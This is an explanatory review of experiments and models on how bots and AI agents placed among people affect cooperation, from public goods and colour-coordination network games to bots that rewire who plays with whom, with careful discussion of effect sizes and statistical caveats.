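# How AI agents placed among people change human cooperation

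## The games, the norms and how experiments place machines among people

To study cooperation between people and machines, researchers put computer programs into pairs, groups or networks of people, have everyone play a game for real money, and measure how much the people cooperate. Some programs are bots, which follow a fixed rule that the experimenters wrote. Others are AI agents, which choose their own moves and in recent studies are usually language models. A mixed group contains both people and machines, or the experimenters have said that it does.

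Economists have used computer players in experiments for over fifty years, mostly as scripted opponents that let them control one side of a game and observe the other. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 such experiments and concluded that people act more selfishly and more rationally when they face computers, and often learn to exploit them. But March points out that few of those studies set out to examine how people treat machines. Newer studies do, because programs now trade in markets and allocate electricity on power grids, where their choices interact with people's.

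### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. For example, two cooperators might earn $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns $5 and leaves the cooperator nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does ($5 against $3, or $1 against nothing), yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. If the players meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's past behaviour. The best-known rule for doing so is tit-for-tat, which is to cooperate first and then copy the partner's last move. According to March, early experiments found that people cooperated much more with computers playing tit-for-tat than with computers that cooperated at a fixed rate.

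In a coordination game, players gain by fitting their choices together. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. The difficulty is guessing what the other will do, not overcoming selfishness. In some versions the players need to choose differently, as when everyone wants the emptier of two roads.

The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Each of *n* players has *E* tokens and decides how many, *g*, to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by *m* and splits it equally, so that player *i* earns

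πᵢ = E − gᵢ + (m/n) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Each token a player contributes returns *m/n* tokens to that player. If *m/n* is below 1, each player earns most by contributing nothing, but the group earns most when everyone contributes everything, as long as *m* is above 1. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) gave each of four players 100 tokens and multiplied the pot by 1.5, so each contributed token returned 0.375 tokens to its contributor and 1.5 to the group as a whole. The table shows one player's earnings when each player contributes either everything or nothing.

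| Other players who pay in 100 | Earnings from paying in 100 | Earnings from keeping 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 75 | 137.5 |
| 2 | 112.5 | 175 |
| 3 | 150 | 212.5 |

If all four players contribute their tokens, each ends with 150, and if all four keep them, each ends with 100. If only one keeps them, that player ends with 212.5 and the other three with 112.5 each. Whatever the others do, a player earns 62.5 more by keeping the tokens than by contributing them. A machine that always contributes 100 raises everyone else's earnings but doesn't change their selfish reason to keep their tokens. If such a machine changes how much people contribute, it has to do so through what they believe, what they think is proper or how they feel.

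A machine that matches the group's previous average gives people slightly more reason to contribute. An extra token from one person raises the machine's later contributions by a total of a third of a token, which returns another 0.125 tokens to that person. Their total return is 0.5 tokens, so they still lose half of the extra token.

The arithmetic changes when the group has to reach a target. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used a threshold game in which six players start with 40 units each and pay in 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group has paid in 120 by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it. An equal share is 20 units per player. If one player is a machine that pays 4 every round, the other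 five need to pay only 80 between them, or 16 each. Three such machines reach the target alone. Paying can also be the selfish choice. If the group is 4 short in the last round and no one else pays, a player with 20 units left keeps 16 for certain by paying 4, but only 2 on average by refusing.

### Conditional cooperation and the decline over rounds

People contribute a good deal in public goods games even though each would earn more by keeping everything. Much of this is conditional cooperation, which means contributing more when others contribute more. To measure it, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students in Zurich fill in a table showing how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. The table set the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so a generous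 answer could cost money. Half the students gave more as the others gave more, and about 30% entered zero on every line. Another 14% gave more until the others gave about half their tokens, then gave less. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the exercise with 140 students and classed 55% as conditional cooperators and 23% as free-riders.

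*Nudge for (the Public) Good* summarizes earlier work in which contributions usually start at 40–60% of what players have and then fall. Fischbacher and Gächter attribute this fall to most conditional cooperators only partly matching what others give. In every round, they asked players to guess what the others would give, paid them for accurate guesses, and found that players shifted their expectations part of the way towards what they had last seen. When players also give a little less than they expect from others, total contributions fall even if nobody is a pure free-rider. If everyone gave 90% of the previous round's average, a group that started at 50 tokens would be down to about 19 by round ten.

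Experiments with computers are central to a rival explanation, that most players are self-interested, misunderstand the game at first, and learn. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) reach this conclusion in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*. They truthfully told 616 participants in Lausanne that for one round their groupmates were computers making random choices. Contributing could help nobody, but 82% of participants still contributed something, and the average contribution was 41% of their money. In the main game with real people, contributions fell by 3.6 percentage points a round in groups whose members saw only their own earnings and by 1.9 in groups whose members saw only what the others gave. The average decline across 237 earlier games was 2.4 points a round.

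Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They trained players more thoroughly and found that players gave more with people than with computers. They suggest that social norms may account for much of the remaining giving to computers. In reply, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of players in the second experiment still got a basic question about the payoffs wrong. In another reply, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) argued that the substantial giving to computers itself looked like confusion. But *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports that telling players which strategy earns most made no significant difference to what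 they gave, which is evidence against the confusion explanation.

People probably contribute both out of social motives and by mistake. March's review puts contributions alongside computers at around half the usual level, which is consistent with both explanations. The mistakes matter for everything that follows, because someone who wrongly thinks that the best move depends on what the others do will contribute more when a machine is generous, for purely selfish reasons, and in the data this looks just like a social response.

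### Descriptive and injunctive norms

A descriptive norm is a shared belief about what most people in the group do, and an injunctive norm is a shared belief about what they ought to do. The two can differ. An office may agree that people should wash their own cups while everyone knows that hardly anybody does. In a group of people and machines, the norms might differ in a new way, because a machine that contributes everything raises the group's average, but people may not count it as evidence of what people do.

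Mutzner and colleagues measured both norms after the game. For the descriptive norm, participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how much they thought the others had contributed. For the injunctive norm, they used the same kind of slider to show how much they thought others expected people to give, and they also rated contributions of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 tokens on a four-point scale of social appropriateness. The rating task comes from the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber, who paid people for choosing the same rating as most other participants. That payment makes the task a coordination game, in which a person's best guess is whatever they think the shared view is.

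The timing of such measures can bias the answers. People who answer after playing may adjust their view of the norm to fit what they did. Asking during the game may change how they play. Burton-Chellew and Guérin left out questions about expectations because guessing what others will give might prompt players to cooperate conditionally when they would not otherwise have thought to do so.

### Four ways to respond to a cooperative machine

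When a machine in the group cooperates generously, people may imitate it, exploit it, give less because it gives more, or behave as they would have without it. We can seldom tell which of these happened from the average level of cooperation alone.

Imitation would show up as contributions that rise when the experimenters assign a more generous machine. But copying often earns more, or seems to, so it can be hard to separate from self-interest. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani, 2025) separated the two with a game in which the less popular choice always earned more. Each of 1,997 people played 11 rounds against 20 bots, and the share of bots that cooperated rose from 10% to 90%. In response, 30% of the participants moved with the majority, 50% moved away from it and 20% did not change. The 30% probably overstates the share of real imitators,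 since a person choosing at random would be classed as moving with the majority about as often as away from it. The group averages are stronger evidence of imitation, because 51.7% of people still cooperated when 90% of the bots did, even though they would have earned more by not cooperating.

To show exploitation, an experiment must measure both what a person expects the partner to do and what the person then does. Someone who defects because they expect the machine to defect is only being cautious. Exploitation means expecting the partner to cooperate and defecting anyway. If people do this more often against machines than against other people, part of the reason is that the partner is a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an attitude that would produce this pattern, in which people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel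 less obliged to cooperate in return.

In a threshold game, a generous partner gives people a reason to contribute less, whether that partner is a human or a machine, so giving less beside a generous machine isn't necessarily exploitation. If people are compensating for what the machine gives, they should also give more beside a stingy one, keeping the group's total close to the target. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *The art of compensation*, using a mathematical model in which simulated players copy whoever earns most. When failure was likely to be costly, cooperation among these players fell sharply if the programs in their groups cooperated and rose if the programs did not. The model includes payoffs but not norms or feelings, and there is less data from real groups. When Fernández Domingos and colleagues filled half the places in their groups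 with programs, 11 of 16 mixed groups reached the target, compared with 8 of 12 all-human groups, but samples that small could hide a large difference. In the linear game, nobody has a financial reason to cut back like this, though the people with hump-shaped tables do something similar.

Indifference is the hardest response to establish, because a small or noisy experiment can also fail to find a difference that exists. Researchers need to say in advance how small a difference would count as none, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. Mutzner and colleagues set the limit at 5 tokens out of 100, though they had not registered that test before collecting the data. Researchers also need to check how individual responses vary, because imitators and exploiters can cancel each other out and produce an average of zero. Players who learn only the group's total cannot tell a generous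 machine from a generous neighbour, so their apparent indifference may just reflect a lack of information.

### Separating the label from the behaviour

If people cooperate less with a program than with a human stranger, the program may have played badly, or people may have treated it differently because it was a program. The strategy effect is the change in cooperation caused by what the partner does, with the label held constant, and the label effect is the change caused by telling people that the partner is a machine, with its actions held constant. A study that compares ordinary human pairs with people facing an openly labelled bot mixes the two effects.

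Experimenters usually vary a partner's label and its strategy independently. Mutzner and colleagues placed one bot in each group of three people, called it either a human or an AI, and had it contribute everything, contribute nothing or match the previous average, which made six conditions. Comparing the two labels under the same rule isolates the effect of the label, and comparing rules under the same label isolates the effect of the strategy. The design can also show whether the two interact, for instance whether people resent a free-riding machine less than a free-riding person. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of design. Under either label, the odds that a participant cooperated were about 2.5 times as high with a tit-for-tat partner as with one that chose at random.

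Some researchers also use real people as partners. In a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, which Yasseri and colleagues describe, participants played with a person or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Presenting a person as a machine keeps the quirks of human play and changes only the label. But the partner's actions are then only approximately constant, because a partner who reacts will act differently once participants start treating "the machine" worse. After the first round, the effects of the label and the partner's behaviour are therefore hard to separate. Tit-for-tat bots and AI agents present the same problem, and only a bot with a fixed sequence of moves avoids it.

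Participants may also give less to a partner labelled as a bot simply because money given to a bot, unlike money given to a person, normally makes nobody better off. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, found that people did not think bots want money, but did think bots act as if they wanted it, because someone programmed them to. That makes the games meaningful to play with a bot, even though giving it money still normally benefits nobody.

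### Deception and suspicion

Many economists will not tell participants that a bot is a person, because that is deception. March's review excluded every study that deceived its participants, and the Lausanne laboratory that Burton-Chellew and Guérin used forbids deception. The objection is practical as well as ethical, since participants who have learned that experimenters lie may stop believing any instructions.

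Experimenters can keep the behaviour human without deceiving participants by having computers replay the choices of earlier human players and telling participants so. They can also announce the probability that a partner is a computer, as in a 1993 experiment that March describes, where James Andreoni and John Miller sometimes matched people with a computer that played tit-for-tat. Verginer and colleagues took a middle course, calling the opponents "Bots" for half the participants and "Players" for the rest, whom they told the truth afterwards. None of these methods makes people quite as certain that a scripted partner is human as lying to them does.

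The lie works only if people believe it. When Mutzner and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had ever doubted the description of the group, 44 of 236 (18.6%) said yes. If those people ignored the label, a true label effect of 5 tokens would appear as about 4. Doubt can therefore hide a real effect, which matters most when a study finds no difference. One safeguard is to check that participants noticed the label. In Verginer and colleagues' experiment, people who knew they faced bots held different beliefs about their opponents but still made nearly the same choices, so inattention cannot explain the result.

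Excluding participants who doubt what they were told about their partner can bias the results. Their suspicion may come from how the partner played or what the experimenters called it, and removing them then undoes the random assignment that made the groups comparable. For this reason, Mutzner and colleagues kept everyone in their main analysis and ran a second one without the doubters. The effect of the label was not statistically significant in either, though the second estimate was less precise because the sample was smaller.

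## Bots that make random moves in a colour coordination game

A coordination game can show how machines affect a group when selfishness isn't the problem. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) put three simple bots into groups of people trying to solve a colouring puzzle together. When the bots held the best-connected positions and chose a colour at random 10% of the time, the median group finished in less than half the usual time. Bots that held other positions, or that chose at random more often or never, made no clear difference.

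### The puzzle and the bots

The puzzle comes from *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* (Kearns, Suri and Montfort, 2006). Each of 38 students controlled one point in a network and tried to choose a colour that none of their neighbours had. University departments face a similar problem when they book rooms, since overlapping events need different rooms. The students solved 25 of 26 puzzles on networks based on a ring, but only 6 of 12 on networks with a few highly connected hubs.

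Shirado and Christakis used a harder version of the game. Each of their networks had 20 positions, most with only a few links but some with six or more. Players had three colours to choose from and could switch at any time, but they saw only their own colour and those of their direct neighbours. Depending on the network, there were between 6 and 13,824 ways to colour it so that no neighbours matched. Each person received $2 for taking part and a bonus of up to $3, which shrank as the group took longer. If any two neighbours still had the same colour after five minutes, nobody got a bonus.

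The experimenters recruited 4,000 people online for 230 sessions. In 30 of these, people filled all 20 positions. In another 180, three bots replaced three of the people without the participants' knowledge. Each bot made a decision every 1.5 seconds, about the time a person needs to click on a colour. It picked one of the three colours at random with a probability of 0%, 10% or 30%, depending on the session. Otherwise it switched to the colour least common among its neighbours, or kept its own if no colour was rarer. The bots occupied the three positions with the most links, the three with the fewest, or three chosen at random. Each of the nine combinations of randomness and position was used in 20 sessions.

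The last 20 sessions had no bots. Instead, the experimenters fixed the colours of three central positions to match a known solution.

The main outcome was how long each group took. Shirado and Christakis also counted the conflicts (pairs of neighbours with the same colour), timed how long groups spent in conflicts that no single player could fix, and recorded how often people switched to a colour that created more conflicts.

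### Why a random move can help

Suppose players A, B, C and D stand in a line, can choose only red or green, and have chosen red, green, green and red. B and C conflict. If B turns red, it conflicts with A instead, and if C turns red, it conflicts with D. If A or D turns green, that adds a conflict. No single change reduces the number of conflicts, so players who change colour only when it helps keep the colours they have. But if B turns red at random, A now has the same colour as its only neighbour, so A turns green. The line is then green, red, green, red, with no conflicts.

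This line stays stuck only if players don't move when two colours are equally bad. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random Choices can Facilitate the Solving of Collective Network Coloring Problems*, simulated programs that broke such ties at random, and found that the smallest two-colour network that can still get stuck has six positions. It is the same line with one more outer neighbour each for B and C. If B and C are green and all four outer players are red, B would go from one conflict to two by turning red, so B is better off staying green.

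With no other randomness, this six-player network got stuck from 29 in 120 random starts, or about 24%. Jones and colleagues derived formulas for the risk of getting stuck when some players are noisy programs. If each player has a 15% chance of being one, which matches three bots among 20 players, the risk falls to about 9% when the programs move at random at any time, but only to about 17% when they do so only while in conflict themselves. The difference comes from the outer players, who have no conflicts of their own, but one of whom can free the middle by creating a conflict there. Shirado and Christakis's bots moved at random whether or not they had a conflict, and Jones and colleagues suggest this may explain how so few bots had such a large effect.

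People sometimes create conflicts on purpose. Kearns and colleagues counted 181 times when a student switched from a conflict-free colour to one that caused a conflict, and many students said they had done this to disrupt a stuck network. In Shirado and Christakis's all-human sessions, groups did best when their three best-connected members made such moves at a moderate rate.

Too much noise makes the puzzle harder to solve because every conflict must be gone at the same moment. At 10% noise, at least one of the three bots picks at random in 27% of the 1.5-second steps. At 30% noise, this happens in 66% of steps, so people keep adjusting to colours that are about to change again.

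A bot's random moves disturb all its neighbours, so a central bot, which has more links, can do more to free a stuck group but also more to spoil a nearly finished solution. In the simulations by Jones and colleagues, too, random moves did more harm in networks where players had many links.

### How the groups did

Without bots, 20 of 30 groups solved the puzzle, and the median time was 232.4 seconds. The table gives the results with bots, taken from the paper's supplementary information, with unsolved puzzles counted as 300 seconds.

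| Position of the three bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | 12 of 20 solved, 170.6 s | 17 of 20 solved, 103.1 s | 10 of 20 solved, 298.1 s |
| Fewest links | 10 of 20 solved, 267.2 s | 13 of 20 solved, 159.3 s | 14 of 20 solved, 70.6 s |
| Random | 9 of 20 solved, 300 s | 11 of 20 solved, 269.1 s | 10 of 20 solved, 297.3 s |

Adding bots did not help in general. Across all nine combinations, groups with bots solved 106 of 180 puzzles (59%), compared with 67% for groups without them. Solution times differed significantly from those of the all-human groups only when the bots were central and had 10% noise (p = 0.015).

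That result is less secure than its fame suggests. The evidence is mostly about speed, since the difference in success rates (17 of 20 against 20 of 30) could easily have arisen by chance. The study also made nine comparisons. If bots had no effect, nine independent tests would have a 37% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Shirado and Christakis guarded against this by first testing whether there were any differences among the all-human groups and the nine kinds of mixed group, and found that there were (p = 0.024). A stricter correction, which divides the 5% threshold by nine, would require a p-value below 0.0056. The main test doesn't meet that threshold, but a version adjusted for the number of solutions each network had just does (p = 0.005). The theory predicted that moderate noise would help, which makes a fluke less likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

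The evidence for placing bots at the centre of the network is weaker than the evidence for making central bots moderately noisy. Groups with very noisy bots at the edge had the lowest median time in the table, 70.6 seconds. However, six of these 20 groups never finished, and the times for all 20 did not differ significantly from the all-human times (p = 0.285). The best amount of noise may still be higher at the edge, where each random move disturbs fewer people, but 20 groups per combination are too few to tell.

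When three central positions kept colours from a known solution, 18 of 20 groups succeeded, with a median time of 133.1 seconds. Groups with 10%-noise bots in central positions did about as well, with no significant difference, although the bots looked only at their neighbours. Fixing the colours requires someone to solve the whole puzzle beforehand. In simulations, three fixed colours chosen at random made 62% of the networks impossible to solve. The bots helped most in networks with few solutions, where people were most likely to get stuck.

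### Changes in people's own play

In the all-human groups, people who could not gain by moving still made moves that added conflicts about 4% of the time. Central bots changed this rate, depending on how noisy they were. With noiseless bots, people made fewer such moves, and those with a moderate number of links spent longer in conflicts they could not fix. With 10% noise, people near the centre made more of these moves and people at the edge made fewer. With 30% noise, people all over the network became more erratic.

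In the regression in the supplementary information, each bot next to a person raised the odds of a move that added conflicts by about 20% at 10% noise. At 30% noise, people with no bot beside them were also affected. For someone with two human neighbours, the odds were about 22% higher than in sessions with noiseless bots.

Groups with 10%-noise central bots also spent less time in conflicts that no single player could fix, even on links between people who had no bot as a neighbour. Shirado and Christakis conclude that simple bots can "serve a teaching function" by changing how people deal with one another, but that may be too strong. When a bot gets one part of a network unstuck, the colour changes spread outwards and can clear distant conflicts even if everyone plays as before. Some of the extra moves that added conflicts may also be mistimed reactions, because a person who takes a second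 and a half to respond to a bot's colour may click just after the bot has changed it back. Each person played only one session, so the experiment could not show whether anyone played differently once the bots were gone.

People were less satisfied with their neighbours' actions when the bots beside them made more random moves, and they liked the bots that made none best. A company that tuned such bots by user ratings would therefore remove the random moves that made them useful.

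The noiseless bots also show a risk of putting well-behaved machines in central positions. They reduced the number of conflicts but made the ones that got stuck last longer. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) conjecture in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* that a modern AI agent at the hub of a human group will similarly speed up agreement but risk settling hard problems too early.

### When people knew about the bots

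People in the main sessions were not told that some players were bots, so those sessions measured only the effect of the bots' strategy. To test whether labelling the bots changed the results, Shirado and Christakis ran 20 more sessions with another 340 people. They used the same networks and the same central bots, which made random moves 10% of the time, but told people that bots were playing and marked them with a "B" on the screen.

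The typical solution time was 153.4 seconds when the bots were labelled, compared with 103.1 when they were hidden. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.435), but a comparison of 20 sessions with 20 could easily miss a real slowdown, and one of 50 seconds would cancel almost 40% of the time that the hidden bots saved. The data therefore don't quite support Shirado and Christakis's conclusion that the bots work equally well when people know about them. The groups with labelled bots were still faster than the typical all-human group, which gives the main finding some support from new participants.

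The label did affect how some people reasoned. One participant focused on the human neighbours, assuming the bots more or less knew what they were doing. Another kept changing colour to give the bots a chance to resolve conflicts with their other neighbours.

### Other tasks

Randomness helps when a group is stuck, but not every group gets stuck. In *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* (Ueshima, Jones and Christakis, 2024), groups of 15 people searched for a hidden noun among 20,000 and earned more points for words closer in meaning to it. Some games also included two bots that passed words between parts of the group. Bots that passed on a randomly chosen word brought no meaningful improvement. Bots that passed on the word most similar to the other suggestions helped when the game contained few misleading clues, probably because they spread good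 guesses.

Bots that imitate people don't always help either. The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) describes a group-formation game in which bots trained on human behaviour adapted more slowly than people and made mixed groups do worse than all-human ones.

Language models can get stuck because they all move at once, unlike the people in Shirado and Christakis's groups, who got stuck because nobody moved. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested copies of the same model on colouring small rings, with no people involved and every copy moving at the same time. Copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, kept changing colour together and never resolved their conflicts. Copies of o3, a stronger reasoning model, learned to wait a turn and see whether a neighbour moved first. In a short trial, GPT-5.1 used the players' ID numbers to decide who should move. In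 both studies, it helped when some players behaved differently from the rest.

### Shared interests

Nobody in the colour game could exploit a bot, because everyone's bonus depended on when the whole group finished. A person who left a conflict for someone else to fix lost money along with the rest of the group. A random move cost the player who made it money only if it delayed the group.

In many real coordination problems, as Gächter (2017) points out in *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, people often have private reasons to keep an arrangement that works for them, even when the wider group would gain if they gave it up. A supplier with a convenient delivery schedule, for example, may refuse to change it for the sake of the whole supply chain. The 2006 experiment partly addresses this concern. In one of its two sessions, Kearns and colleagues paid students for ending with no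 conflicts of their own, whether or not the whole network was solved, and the results were much the same. But only the final colours counted, so these students could create a temporary conflict without losing anything, whereas a supplier who disrupts deliveries for a month loses out during that month.

Random moves by bots help in the colour game because players benefit from responding in ways that solve it. Once B has turned red, for example, A gains by turning green, which completes the solution. In a public goods game, players gain by not contributing, so a bot's random contribution doesn't lead people to contribute unless they feel that they ought to. The colour experiment could not test whether bots can create that feeling, because players never had to give anything up. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020)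 used a public goods game and found that neither bots that always cooperated nor bots that played tit-for-tat stopped cooperation from declining.

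## Bots that change who plays with whom in a public goods network

In their 2020 experiment, Shirado and Christakis also tested bots that tried to change who played with whom. When these bots suggested that people cut their ties to defectors, the share of people who cooperated rose from 60.4% in the first round to 79.4% in the last. In groups without bots, it fell from 65.1% to 36.4%.

### The game and the bots

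The study placed 1,024 people in 64 networks of 16. Each person started with $1, and people had between four and five human neighbours on average. In each round, a person either cooperated with all their neighbours, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents, or defected against all of them, paying and giving nothing. Someone with five neighbours, three of whom cooperated, would gain 5 cents by cooperating and 30 by defecting. The game lasted 30 rounds, but players did not know when it would end.

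After each round, the software randomly picked 5% of all pairs of people, or about six pairs. One person in each pair could cut the tie between them if there was one, or create one without the other's consent if there wasn't. The person deciding knew whether the other had just cooperated or defected.

In most conditions, Shirado and Christakis added 16 bots, each tied to a different person, without telling the participants. Some bots always cooperated and some played tit-for-tat. Three other kinds always cooperated and gave their human neighbour an extra chance to change a tie with someone, which the neighbour could decline. "Random" bots picked that someone at random, "engaged" bots suggested new ties to cooperators, and "disengaged" bots suggested cutting ties to defectors. Eight groups played in each condition.

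| Bots in the network | Cooperating in the first round | Cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Engaged | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Disengaged | 60.4% | 79.4% |

With bots that always cooperated or played tit-for-tat, cooperation declined much as it did without bots.

The 19-point rise probably overstates the effect of the disengaged bots, because their groups started below the overall average of 68.2%. The final rounds are a better comparison: groups with random bots ended about 32 points above groups without bots, and groups with disengaged bots ended another 11 points higher. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from extra chances to change ties, as long as some of those were chances to cut them. Each condition had only eight groups, but in a regression on individual choices, the disengaged bots outperformed every alternative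 (p < 0.001).

The percentages also measure how many people cooperated, not how much money they gave. Disengaged bots at first reduced the number of ties, so each cooperator gave to fewer people. By the last round, these groups had about as many ties as groups without bots.

### How the bots chose which ties to suggest

A disengaged bot offered its human neighbour a chance to cut a tie to someone who had defected in the last round, whether or not the neighbour had cooperated.

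In a second experiment with eight more groups, Shirado and Christakis used a single bot with five ties, about as many as a typical person. After each round, it applied these rules to the people it was tied to:

1. If the person had defected, the bot dropped its own tie to them and connected to a randomly chosen cooperator instead.
2. If the person had cooperated but had a neighbour who defected, the bot suggested cutting the tie to that neighbour.
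3. If the person and all their neighbours had cooperated, the bot suggested a tie to another cooperator.

This one bot also raised cooperation significantly compared with groups without bots. It eventually suggested new ties more than half the time, although that strategy had failed when bots used it from the start. By then, the new ties mostly connected cooperators who had few defectors around them. The bot gradually moved to the edge of the network.

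### Why changing ties worked better than cooperating

As in other public goods games, a bot that always cooperates gives people no financial reason to do the same. A tit-for-tat bot does, but here the incentive was too small to cover the cost of cooperating. With 5.4 neighbours on average, including the bot, a person spent about 27 cents a round to cooperate, and the bot paid back only 10 cents in the next round. For cooperation to pay for itself this way, half of a person's neighbours would have to play tit-for-tat, but bots made up only about 18% of them.

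Cutting a tie to a defector raises the cooperator's earnings and lowers the defector's. Suppose a cooperator has five neighbours, one of whom defects. The cooperator receives 40 cents and pays 25 each round. Without the defector, the cooperator still receives 40 cents but pays only 20, and now has only cooperating neighbours. The defector receives 10 cents less each round. Cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors in the groups with disengaged bots, but not in the other conditions.

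People were more likely to cooperate when they had fewer neighbours and when more of those neighbours cooperated. Losing a defector therefore made cooperation more likely, while gaining a cooperator had little effect because the extra neighbour offset the benefit. Engaged bots also introduced defectors to cooperators, who then had to pay for an extra neighbour and got nothing back from that neighbour.

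The disengaged bots still worked when participants knew which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from them. By contrast, *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* reports that people helped less when they knew their network contained bots, largely because they thought bots less deserving. The results may differ because people in Shirado and Christakis's game could not give less to a bot without also giving less to their human neighbours.

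### Did people change, or only their neighbours?

The same people stayed in each group, so sorting cooperators into clusters would not by itself have raised average cooperation. Some people who had been defecting must have begun to cooperate. A conditional cooperator will give more among cooperators than among defectors, and a selfish person may cooperate to avoid losing profitable ties. These responses are enough to explain the results without any change in people's dispositions. Shirado and Christakis did not move people to new groups afterwards, so they could not show that anyone had become more cooperative in general.

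A later experiment suggests that fear of losing ties was not the main reason. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, used nearly the same game, with 16 people per group and 15 rounds. Instead of placing bots among the players, they used a program that could see the whole network and recommended which ties to make or cut. They trained one version by trial and error on simulated players. Groups advised by this version ended with 77.7% of people cooperating, compared with 42.8% in groups whose ties never changed.

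This program moved defectors into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, rather than isolating them, and became stricter only as the game went on. Cooperation rose even though defectors, on average, never earned less than cooperators. This fits conditional cooperation better than a fear of exclusion, although some people may still have worried about losing ties. McKee and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that copied the program's pattern of recommendations, and it worked about as well. A version that created a similar number of ties without regard to who had cooperated did not stop the decline in cooperation.

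McKee and colleagues also tested a rule based on Shirado and Christakis's bots, which separated defectors from cooperators and connected cooperators with one another. Cooperation fell under this rule, ending at 61.2%, so the 2020 result may not be robust. But the test had half as many rounds as the 2020 experiment and no cooperative bots among the players, and unlike the disengaged bots, the rule did not break ties between two defectors. The program trained by trial and error almost always recommended breaking such ties. Its success and the 2020 regression both suggest that defectors are most likely to start cooperating when they have few neighbours and nearly all of them cooperate.

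### Bots that share nothing

A bot can also change whom people deal with without suggesting anything. In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, Shirado, Hou and Jung (2023) placed 496 people in 120 networks, each with five players in a line. In each of ten rounds, players received 30 units that were worthless to them but worth money to their neighbours, and decided how much to give to each neighbour. Giving therefore cost nothing directly, unlike in a public goods game, but units given to one neighbour could not go to another.

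When five players, A, B, C, D and E, are connected in a line, B and D have the strongest positions. A can trade only with B, and E only with D, but B and D each have two possible partners. This changes if a stingy bot, which gives nothing, takes C's place. B and D then have little reason to keep giving to it, which leaves two pairs, A with B and D with E, who can exchange everything they have.

With a stingy bot in the middle, people's average satisfaction rose from 0.59 to 1.10 on a scale from −3 to 3. Satisfaction rose from −0.43 to 1.36 for the players at the ends but fell from 1.62 to 0.81 for B and D. People's average earnings did not fall significantly, although the bot gave them nothing. When the bot took B's or D's place instead, average satisfaction fell from 0.35 to −0.16 because one player at the end had no useful partner left.

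The changes in average satisfaction are only weakly supported. Shirado and colleagues preregistered one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.044 and 0.049, but neither result would be significant in a two-sided test. The gain for players at the ends was much clearer (p < 0.001).

Shirado and colleagues also tested reciprocal bots, which divided everything they had among their neighbours in proportion to what each had given them. When placed in the middle of the line, these bots did not significantly raise people's earnings, partly because people gave less, leaving 29.1% of their units unused compared with 23.5% in all-human groups.

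Most people in the experiment tried to return what they received, with or without a bot. The stingy bot in the middle seems to have helped by making it easier to return everything. Someone who receives 20 units from each of two neighbours cannot give 20 back to both, but can repay a single partner. As in the 2020 experiment, a change in people's situation could improve their behaviour even if their dispositions stayed the same.

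### What models predict as machines become more common

The bots in these experiments held a small share of the positions or ties. Researchers have used mathematics and computer simulations to study what would happen if machines made up much more of a population. In the models below, all the players are simulated and tend to copy those who earn more, which is at best a rough description of how people learn.

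#### Machines that copy people

In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) simulated 1,024 players in a public goods game with groups of five. Without machines, contributing benefited a player only if the multiplier was at least 5.

Machines that always contributed did not change this threshold. When players could set how often the machines around them contributed, they made the machines contribute and kept their own tokens. Only machines that copied the player lowered the threshold. If *n* is the group size and ρ is the share of the other members who are copying machines, contributing pays when the multiplier *m* satisfies

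m ≥ n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

Each token a player contributes brings in another from every copying machine, so contributing becomes worthwhile at a lower multiplier. In a group of five, the multiplier must exceed 5 without machines, 2.5 if one of the other four members is a copying machine, and about 1.7 if two are. If all four are, any multiplier above 1 is enough.

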